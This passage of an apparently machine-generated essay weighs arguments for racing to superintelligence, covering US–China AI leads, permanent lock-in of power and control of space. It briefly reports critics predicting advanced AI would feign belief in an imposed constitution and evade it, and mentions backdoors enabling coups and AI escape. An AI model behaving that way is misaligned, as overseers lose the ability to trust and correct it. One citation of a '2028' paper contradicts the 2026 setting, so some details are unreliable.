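| The same, in cyber only | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

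Epoch estimated a lag of four months for open-weight models and seven months for China. The leading open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so China can't have been further behind than they were, and the difference between the two estimates must come from their different periods and methods. Epoch's earlier estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

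Headlines often feature the most striking comparison. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says that Moonshot took 93 days to match one American model, but that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

### Turnover among American companies

Since late 2022, one or two companies at a time have usually led Artificial Analysis's index. By 17 July 2026, it counted six companies with a model above 50 points: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta. Google, whose best model had been a strong competitor earlier in the year, was not among them.

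Google caught up quickly. On 30 September, its Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 12 points above Google's previous best. When a new version of the index appeared on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The next day, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a score of 59 for Google's newer model. Google's lead lasted less than three weeks. By 17 November, Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

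A one-point lead is small enough to depend on the choice of tests, and Opus 5.5 remained ahead of Carbon as a coding agent. Google's return is more informative because its published scores in August would have made it seem to be falling out of the race, when it was probably a few weeks from finishing a model as good as OpenAI's.

### How followers catch up

The most obvious way for rivals to catch up is by reading published research. Even an announcement can help, since rivals learn from it that an approach works. But leading companies have become more secretive. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 were fully open-source, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index. Chinese and open-weight developers still stayed within several months of the leaders, so they either needed few of the missing details or got them in other ways.

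Staff take knowledge with them when they change companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Mark Zuckerberg has offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion. Researchers can move between San Francisco companies much more easily than between San Francisco and Beijing, which may be one reason American companies overtake one another faster than Chinese companies catch up with them.

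Distillation lets a follower train on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers, and it cites a former ByteDance researcher who describes the practice as a shortcut that saves companies from building their own supply of training data. Distillation is better for staying close behind than for overtaking, because a follower can't query a model that its developer keeps private and still needs a good deal of computing power to train the copy.

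Chinese companies also use American chips in ways that export controls are supposed to prevent or don't cover. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asian data centres. Renting chips there doesn't break American export law, which restricts the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

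Stealing the weights of the leader's model would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief would have the model the same day. The thief would still need enough chips to run it widely and to train the next one.

Most of these details about China come from Anthropic's 2028 paper, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors. The criminal charges and the newspaper report don't depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic's claim that distillation and chips obtained through loopholes explain how China keeps up is harder to check, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how good their models would be without distillation and those chips.

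### What might preserve a lead

Computing power is America's clearest advantage. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures cover only two manufacturers. China also uses imported chips, and American companies also use chips from Google and Amazon. For the two countries, Anthropic cites a study in which America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if America tightened its export controls.

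Export policy can greatly change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. In 2025, Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell China its better chips.

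Investment helps pay for chips and researchers. Stanford counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. These figures exclude state money, and Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

The measured lead of four to eight months is shorter than the one to two years that Alexander expects from a tenfold advantage in compute. China's copying and smuggling may explain the difference. That is roughly Anthropic's view, and it would fit the company's forecast that closing the loopholes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It is also possible that a tenfold advantage produces a smaller lead than Alexander thinks, or that American companies' best models are much further ahead than their public ones.

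Many people in Washington worry that safety rules would use up the lead. Alexander looked at the main American bills of 2025, which would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that testing would cost about $25 million, or about 0.1% of a training run that might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delay and extra complexity would raise the total to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, which would bring a tenfold advantage in compute down to about 9.8-fold.

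By his own conversion from compute to time, that sets America back three to six days. Selling enough chips to cut the advantage from tenfold to twofold would set it back 8 to 17 months. The comparison is rough because the chip projections cover one year's additions, not the total. But even if he had underestimated the burden of safety rules tenfold, the chip sales would still set America back more.

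Alexander's estimate doesn't cover the waiting periods of weeks or months that Amodei has since proposed. It also doesn't cover rules that discourage hospitals or small businesses from using AI, which Alexander thinks could do more harm to America's position. Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. For example, a California law he discusses requires developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and better protection would make it harder for China to steal them and for an AI to escape.

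### Whether past leads are a guide

This record counts against the winner-takes-all premise. Followers have kept within months of the leader with a fraction of its money and chips, even though the United States has restricted chip exports since 2022 and the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods. If followers can keep up despite these efforts to stop them, a company that reaches superintelligence first should expect rivals to reach it too, probably within a year.

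But all of the leads up to early 2026 arose when human researchers set the pace. Having better AI did not help a laboratory discover new methods much faster than its rivals, so little made an early lead grow. Since mid-2026, companies have reported that AI is speeding up AI development. If the best model makes its owner's research much faster, the leader gains an advantage that followers can't get by reading papers or hiring a few people. Ten years of short leads under the old conditions would then be weak evidence of how long the next lead will last.

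The speed-up might also spread to competitors. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories already use American models to accelerate their own research. As long as companies sell their best AI research assistants to anyone who can open an account, the laboratories behind them speed up too.

So far there is little sign of leads widening. The rating gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena was 39 points in March 2026 and again in mid-November, when Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,526 and Kimi K3 scored 1,487, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology news site. AISI wrote in December that the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held" since July. If American progress sped up over those months, Chinese progress sped up by a similar amount. The gap measured by Artificial Analysis jumped from 3 points to 12,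 but only because the tests changed.

A growing Chinese lag on private tests that stay the same from year to year would most clearly change this picture. CAISI estimated the lag at eight months in April and six in June. If the next few leading Chinese models were 12 and then 18 months behind, that would be strong evidence that having a lead now helps a developer extend it. Among American companies, the equivalent would be one developer staying in first place through several rounds of releases while its rivals' new models fell further behind. Claude Fable 5.2 opened a six-point gap over Gemini 4 Carbon, which would be more significant if Google and OpenAI were still below Fable 5.2's score in mid-2027.

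A lead could also widen without public tests showing it. This could happen if companies delayed releasing their best models, or released only weakened versions, while their own researchers used the full ones. Outsiders might then see a steady six-month gap between public models long after the real gap had passed a year. To measure the real gap, governments would need regular access to companies' internal models and to records of how much those models speed up research.

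## Whether the first developer could keep control for good

The second premise of the argument for racing is that a developer that gained a decisive lead could keep it permanently. No empire or dynasty has ever held power forever, so the premise depends on AI removing whatever made earlier ones fall.

### How a project's board could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first project to build AGI could end up ruling the world without setting out to. If its developers can control their AI, they have to decide what it obeys. They will probably write it a constitution, but any constitution has gaps and sometimes needs amending, and the project's governing board is the obvious body to settle such questions. The board would then control the project's later systems too. If an intelligence explosion makes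 those systems more powerful than everyone else's armies and economies, the board would have the final say over everything. It could choose to give power back, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to elected leaders, but that decision would be its own.

MacAskill and Hadshar present this as one possibility among several and call their note work in progress. They explain how a board might come to power but don't show that it would stay in power. Its members can quarrel, retire and die, and a chief executive might outwit them or start ignoring them. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever actually controls a superintelligence uses it to overthrow the authority that was supposed to direct it. One engineer could prepare such a coup by hiding a backdoor in the system.

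### Why regimes have fallen

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that control could last. They examine why governments have failed to last and which of those causes AGI would remove.

| Why regimes fall | Example | What AGI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A dominant power has no equal left to fight |
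| Leaders age and die | Successors changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI doesn't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Soldiers and police switch sides | Armies launch coups, or stand aside and let others do it | Machines do the enforcing and share the regime's goal |
| The public revolts | Rebels win even though the army stays loyal | The regime's machines far outnumber its opponents |
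| New technology spreads new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The regime is too far ahead for an invention to help its opponents, or there is nothing left to invent |

The evidence on death and succession is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. A ruler who didn't age would still need to keep control of the army.

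Foreign rivals can weaken a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. If a regime ruled the whole world, its members would have no other countries to compare it with.

### Keeping a goal intact

Past rulers could record their wishes only in writing, which leaves most questions open. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented two thousand years later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a goal in a mind instead. An AGI could spend a long time learning what an institution's founders want, discuss difficult cases with them, and keep making judgments after they die. The goal could be almost anything, from preserving democracy to honouring a particular religion.

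Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies, comparing them, and correcting any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping in any year, far worse than real hardware. With three copies and a yearly check, most copies would have a given bit wrong about once in 3,400 years. With seven copies, this would happen about once in 3 million years. With 41 copies, a file of 10 trillion bits would have less than one chance in 400 million of suffering an uncorrected error in a billion years.

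These figures assume that the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy every copy in the same building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world, and a saboteur could still attack all of them at once.

Perfect storage protects the original mind, but the systems in daily use have to keep learning, and learning might change their values. The institution could start an untouched copy of the original whenever a hard case arose. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The institution could also reset its working systems often, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and ask several copies the same question in different ways to see whether they agree. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep them all from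 encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress.

All of this requires AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than AI developers do now. The institution would need only human-level AI, so it wouldn't have to control anything much cleverer than its own testers. Without competitors, it could also run checks that are too slow and expensive for a company in a race. But a developer that wins by building superintelligence has to solve the harder version during the race, before it can become the dominant institution.

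### Keeping everyone else in line

The robot army Aschenbrenner describes would free a ruler from relying on soldiers. If loyal machines also ran the power stations and factories, a general strike would achieve nothing, and the ruler would only have to watch for people who attacked the regime.

Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which one AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour. Constant surveillance would then have cost $87,600 a year per person, or about $700 trillion a year for 8 billion people, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would cut the total to $7 trillion a year, which a world transformed by AGI could easily pay.

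The regime might need much less surveillance than that. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It could allow free speech and even elections, since talk alone wouldn't threaten it.

Democracies might also lock in their laws by accident. Governments now detect and punish only some offences, so people can break an unjust law until it changes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI could make "perfect enforcement" possible, which would suppress civil disobedience and could obstruct legal reform.

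### How confident the lock-in argument is

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve its goals as information and that a dominant one could fend off outside threats. They are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing those goals, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by letting everything stagnate. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the evidence justifies giving this at least a 20% chance.

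All of these judgments assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They also assume that the institution already dominates the world, which in the summary of their argument happens because "a large majority of the world's economic and military powers" agree to set it up. A company or country that wins a race has no such agreement, so it would have to achieve the same dominance through its lead alone.

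### Lasting influence without permanent rule

MacAskill makes a weaker claim that is more likely to be true. He thinks events this century could affect the value of the future for about as long as civilisation lasts, even if no ruler or constitution survives that long. He calls this "persistent path-dependence". If the United States rather than China became dominant, its system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but it would start from a different place than China's would have. He also points out that many of the cases people worry about aren't strictly locked in, because the people in power could change course, even though they never do.

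A regime could start with imperfect control and still keep power for good. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are secure for 10 years, use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the government has a 5% chance of losing power in each period, it has a 60% chance of lasting 10 periods, or about 10,000 years, but only a 36% chance of lasting 20 periods, or about 10 million years. It will fall eventually. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each period, the government has about a 90% chance of never falling.

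Two countries could also bind each other, without either one dominating, by having their military and police AI enforce a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that such an agreement could persist even if both sides came to regret it.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would be a very large change for one century, but two-thirds of the variance would remain. So although MacAskill takes lock-in seriously, he doesn't expect the first developer to settle everything.

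### What could still break it

AI systems will probably build their own successors, and values might change a little each time. If each handover has a 99.9% chance of preserving those values, they have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson writes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software can also last for ever, but it "consistently rots".

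Finnveden and colleagues propose checking every system against the stored original instead of against its predecessor, so that small errors don't add up. This is a good solution while the AI stays at about the same level. If the AI keeps improving, the original will be less able to evaluate successors that are far cleverer than it is. The institution could stop improving its AI, but it would then have to stop everyone else from improving theirs.

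Some critics doubt that AI would be loyal. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that advanced systems would treat an imposed constitution as an external constraint, pretend to believe in it and look for ways around it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because a government can't punish it or inspire it to support the regime. Both objections assume that developers fail to give AI the motives they want, since a regime wouldn't need to punish or inspire AI that already wanted to serve it. If developers do fail, the human winner loses control, but Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would then probably rule, so the world would still not go back to normal.

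The rulers may quarrel or change their minds. MacAskill and Hadshar want democracies to build AGI together, partly because a coalition is harder for one person to take over. A simple model in a footnote to their post *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) gives each leader a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders must all agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but the same political movement can win elections in several countries at once. A commenter on the post similarly warns that national politics could merge into "a single global polity with a single point of failure".

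A ruler who expected to have doubts could try to prevent them, since future technology might let people make their own beliefs permanent. But a ruler who gives up the power to change course also gives up some control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how a state that no longer depended on people might serve only its own survival. Such a state would last for a very long time without being under its founders' control.

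An unforeseen invention could also help a challenger, as gunpowder once helped attackers against castles. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a regime with a large enough lead would survive any advantage an invention gave weaker opponents. They are least sure about cyberattacks, because a hack that would do only local damage in a divided world might cripple a centralised one. The stored copies have the same weakness, because if thousands of identical AI systems guard the regime, an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

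### When the state takes over a company's project

A company could lose control to its own government long before any of these problems arose. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the developer least likely to become a world government, because its own state starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can seize the project once the danger is obvious. They expect a government to step in, probably in haste and without consulting other countries.

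The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can act. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the government probably used a type of export-control letter that takes effect immediately and that it had previously used to block chip sales to China. The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. According to a later Lawfare analysis, the two sides disagreed about how serious the security flaw behind the order was, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

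Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed two weeks after the order that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted.

These episodes show that the American government can decide who uses a company's AI. They are weaker evidence that it could take control of a superintelligence. The order blocked access but didn't give officials the model, and Anthropic obeyed. A company whose AI could outmanoeuvre the government might not obey, so the government would have to act before it had overwhelming evidence that this was necessary. The current administration also doesn't seem eager to run AI companies. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president in September praised its preference for working with them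 over regulating them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take them over, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control.

Founders who race because they trust themselves more than their rivals may be building a superintelligence for whoever runs their government when it is finished. Other countries might in turn pressure that government to share the model by threatening war or refusing to supply the parts needed to make chips.

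### Could and would

Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could build an institution that lasts for millions of years. They say much less about whether anyone would build one, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders couldn't later change.

MacAskill thinks some people would probably try to keep control for good. Staying in power helps people protect whatever they value, and a ruler who has held power safely for ten years has little reason to give it up for the next ten. Longer lives would make power more rewarding. He also cites rulers who tried to destroy rival beliefs, such as Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars of southern France from 1209 killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But the Catholic Church lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism in the 16th century. The case is good evidence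 that rulers try to entrench their beliefs, and that it is easier to destroy a rival than to make one's own position permanent.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that a long enough future makes some kind of lock-in likely. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and more than a 99% chance within 5,000. This is a reason to expect somebody's values to become permanent eventually, but not specifically the first developer's, which could have disappeared long before then.

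Someone who argues for racing to stop a rival's permanent dictatorship has to think that the rival would try to make its rule permanent and would probably succeed, not just that it could. The side that wins the race needn't lock in its own values, but a temporary lead would only delay the dictatorship, since a country can lock in its own regime without ruling the world. To prevent the dictatorship for good, the winner would need lasting dominance or a treaty that the rival could never escape.

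People who expect a good future because their own side wins have to believe that it would stay in power, or at least that its influence would last. Doubt about this can change the result of the earlier calculation, in which a rival's victory was worth nothing, a shared future was worth 0.75, and racing was better only if the chance of an outright victory was above about 28%. Someone who gives a lead a 60% chance of becoming decisive would race on that estimate alone. If they also think the winner has only a 40% chance of keeping control, and that power would otherwise end up shared, the chance of a lasting victory is 24%, and they should hold back.

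## Whether control of Earth would extend to the reachable universe

The third premise of the argument for racing is that a government in permanent control of Earth would extend its power to the stars. According to *The most important thing we'll ever do*, if people get space colonisation wrong, "the future will ultimately be fixed", mistakes included. Known physics seems to allow expansion on that scale. It is much less clear that everything would end up with one owner, because whatever makes expansion easy for the leader also makes it easy for everyone else.

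### Launching probes to billions of galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what humanity would need to send a probe to every galaxy within its reach. They were trying to sharpen the puzzle of why no aliens have come here, and were not concerned with which humans launched the probes.

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and use the rock to build factories and more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator weighs 30 grams, including its AI. Nobody knows how to build one, but they point out that a one-gram acorn is a solar-powered machine that builds a large structure. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design.

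The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. They imagine building it out of Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Machines would dig up rock, throw it into space and turn half of it into thin mirrors, which would beam power back to the diggers. If each batch took five years, the swarm would grow slowly at first, but Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four.

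Electromagnetic guns powered by the swarm then fire the probes, which need to carry fuel only for braking.

| Braking rocket | Probe mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
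| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

(They count only bright galaxies, which is the main reason their totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion. The probe masses are for the 30-gram replicator.)

The launch times assume that all of the swarm's power goes to the launch. With a thousandth of that power, the six-hour launch would take about 250 days, so a single government or company could do it alone. Nobody could do it without a swarm, because the same launch would take about seven billion years at the rate humanity uses energy today.

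Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust one of the two weakest points of their plan, along with the efficiency of the rockets. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade, so they would send 40 of the fastest probes to each galaxy. But the number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, reaching each of the most distant galaxies would take more than 700 trillion probes. Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, as Sandberg says in MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), so the fastest probes might have to start from bases outside it, which would add little time on a cosmic scale.

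### When a later launch overtakes an earlier one

Suppose that one group launches first and a rival launches faster probes later. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a simple rule for who arrives first. If the first probes travel at speed v₁ and the rival's leave d years later at speed v₂, both measured as fractions of light speed, the rival is ahead beyond a distance of

$$L = \frac{d}{1/v_1 - 1/v_2}$$

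light years. If the first probes leave at 0.50 of light speed and the rival's leave ten years later at 0.51, then L is 10/(2 − 1.961), or 255 light years. The rival draws level 500 years after its own launch.

The ten-year head start therefore gives the first group a ball of space 255 light years in radius, which contains roughly 280,000 of the Milky Way's some 250 billion stars. The rival reaches everything else first. Over a billion light years, a speed advantage of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so a group that expects its technology to improve should often wait.

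A head start matters much more if both sides travel at the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, because neither can overtake the other. A group that leaves ten years early then arrives ten years early everywhere. Ten years may not be enough, though, since Sandberg estimates that it takes about 40 years to start using a new star system.

Sandberg finds that if two groups start at the same time and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins completely, because it sends faster probes to the same places. The weaker group can try to surprise the stronger one by launching early in secret, or by sending a few very fast probes to the best targets.

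A weaker group can sometimes reach a distant target first by settling nearby space before setting out. In one of Sandberg's examples, the stronger group has 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light years away, which it reaches in 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years to get there directly, but it can arrive in 214 if it first spends some years gathering resources from neighbouring stars. Fewer than 7 years of gathering isn't enough, and more than 40 lets the stronger group get too far ahead. Sandberg calls the stronger group's decision to go straight to the target a major mistake, because it could have gathered resources first too.

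All this supports the third premise for someone who already dominates Earth, because that person would have the most resources. It gives much less support to the idea that a developer a few months ahead in AI would own the galaxies just by launching first. The developer would also have to stop later launches or hold on to whatever its probes reached.

### Three chances to take control

A researcher in space governance divides the contest for control into three stages. Somebody might first take control of Earth with superintelligence or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, somebody might take control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen either, the contest moves to the galaxy. The researcher's personal guess is that the long-term future is about 70% likely to be determined on Earth and 30% in the solar system, with almost no chance that it will be determined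 in the galaxy. The solar system comes before the galaxy because whoever owns the Sun's energy can outpace anyone else's starships or stop them from leaving.

A small lead might be a large advantage in the second stage because a swarm helps to build itself. On the researcher's figures, the collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival who started then would need $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. If the rival invested only $500 million and both swarms then grew at the same rate until they had used all the sunlight, the leader would end up with nearly 99% of it. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun to shade the rival's.

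Tom Davidson, who worked out how one country might outgrow the rest, replied that he doubted space adds anything of its own, because the same growth would happen on Earth first. He guessed that Earth has enough room for that growth to give one country a decisive advantage before anybody builds a swarm. Rough numbers support his guess. Earth receives about 14,000 times as much power in sunlight as humanity uses, and in the toy economy described earlier, the leader pulled 51 times ahead after growing only fiftyfold.

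Unlike Earth, space has no owners yet. A country that wants more land or minerals on Earth has to buy them or fight for them. *How to make the future better* argues that a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority by taking unowned resources in the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty forbids governments to claim territory there, but American law lets companies keep what they mine, and no law stops anyone from collecting sunlight.

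Another participant in the exchange with Davidson agreed that a one-year head start would be decisive, but concluded that nobody would get one because everybody with the technology would start at once. A sceptic objected that almost none of the technology exists, and that developing the rest would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could keep secret. The researcher had given only a 20% chance that someone could pass off an early swarm as asteroid mining, and even then not for long.

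A country could also get its head start by keeping others on the ground. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast from November, discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether America could "pull up the ladder". Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or bombing launch sites. Parrack expects America to build the ability to shut others out but not to use it. Such a blockade would be a much stronger first-mover advantage than a few years of faster growth, but it would depend on winning, or at least deterring, a fight on Earth.

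### Whether the first to arrive could hold on

Sandberg's calculations assume that nobody can take a star system from its owner. A civilisation that can turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use up a lot of resources and gain nothing. This threat wouldn't deter an attacker who only wants to eliminate the owner.

The researcher who proposed the three stages also thinks defence has the advantage, at least between stars that both have Dyson swarms. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and it then waits 100 years more to learn whether they worked. The defender can move its collectors, rebuild them from local material and scatter debris to absorb the first shots. The researcher guesses that an attacker would need at least five times the defender's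 resources, and perhaps 20 times. This estimate is untested, and the defender would have no warning of a light-speed beam unless something in its path reacted first.

The advantage probably reverses just after a probe arrives. A newcomer with a few machines on an asteroid has no swarm or debris shield, so a second probe that lands ten years later might beat it. A century's lead would be much safer.

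Strong defences help the leader keep what it has, but they do the same for anyone who gets away. Getting away would take little energy compared with what a completed swarm would produce. Firing one 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light takes about 10²¹ joules, which is two and a half years of humanity's present energy use. A completed swarm would supply that in eight millionths of a second, and a group that controlled a billionth of the swarm could supply it in about two hours.

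A ruler who wanted the whole reachable universe would therefore have to watch every powerful launcher in the solar system for as long as any existed. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the alternative of sending "police probes" everywhere before anybody escapes. Fugitives could aim for galaxies near the edge of the reachable region, and the expansion of space might put those galaxies out of reach before the police worked out where the fugitives had gone. Policing is easiest while everyone still lives around one star, so the third premise is most plausible for a ruler who has already secured the whole solar system and acts before letting anyone else leave.

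### Whether a founder could bind distant descendants

Even if the ruler of Earth sent a probe with the same instructions to every reachable galaxy and all of them arrived, the ruler couldn't supervise what happened there. A message to Andromeda, one of the nearest large galaxies, takes about 2.5 million years, and the reply takes just as long. The instructions would therefore have to work without supervision.

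Armstrong and Sandberg think direct flights would help preserve the founder's values. If settlers hopped from star to star, thousands of generations of colonies might separate the founder from the frontier, and values could change at each hop. Their plan needs only about two steps to reach any star. If each step had a 99.9% chance of preserving the founder's values, two steps would preserve them 99.8% of the time, compared with 37% for the 1,000 handovers considered earlier.

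But 0.2% of 4.1 billion galaxies is about 8 million galaxies whose colonies have the wrong values, unless all the copies succeed or fail together. That is a tiny loss for a founder who wants most of the universe put to a particular use. It could be a disaster for a founder who needs every colony to obey, for example because a single colony could create enormous suffering or set off a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether such a catastrophe is possible.

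The space supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, suggests sending an enforcer along with the settlers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that stayed more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering. It would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the AI on board. Otherwise the colonists could live as they liked.

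Forethought acknowledges that this would be a form of lock-in, and that a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once. Using many different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

Even a perfect nightwatchman wouldn't give the founder control in the ordinary sense. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of space will have completely cut clusters of galaxies off from one another. After that, no decision-maker could govern them all, and they would have only the founder's original instructions in common. This lock-in without a singleton might satisfy someone who wants certain values to prevail, but not someone who wants to keep ruling.

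### Whether others are already out there

Aliens may already control part of the reachable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards and found that civilisations from about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. None seems to have come, which suggests that expanding civilisations are rare. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because humans could hardly have evolved in a galaxy that another civilisation had already taken apart.

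If settlers from Earth met other civilizations a billion light years away in every direction, they would get about 4 million galaxies instead of 20 billion. That reduction would apply to whoever won on Earth, so, like the size of the universe, it wouldn't change which side ought to win.

### Dividing the galaxies instead of winning them

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, so nobody wins the race, and humanity then shares out the cosmos. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team kept its ideas about auctioning galaxies out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find them too weird. The ideas appear in an epilogue and in the supplement.

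Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among 8 billion people would give each person two and a half. The AI Futures Project would let people sell their claims, perhaps after a waiting period. It also considers releasing the resources slowly, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. If all the galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own today, each would cost about $25,000 by one estimate, and someone with a billion dollars could buy 40,000 of them.

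Critics object most to that result. One argues that a galaxy's energy could keep a mind running, and a thousand galaxies could keep one running for roughly a thousand times as long, so galaxies are not luxuries like bigger houses. People who were poor when AGI arrived would then have permanently shorter lives than the rich, by a wide margin. The critic compares the plan to Russia in the 1990s, when the state gave citizens shares in its companies and most of them sold cheaply to a few buyers. People who expect wealth to be frozen when AGI arrives also have a reason to acquire as much as they can beforehand, which could make the race to AGI worse.

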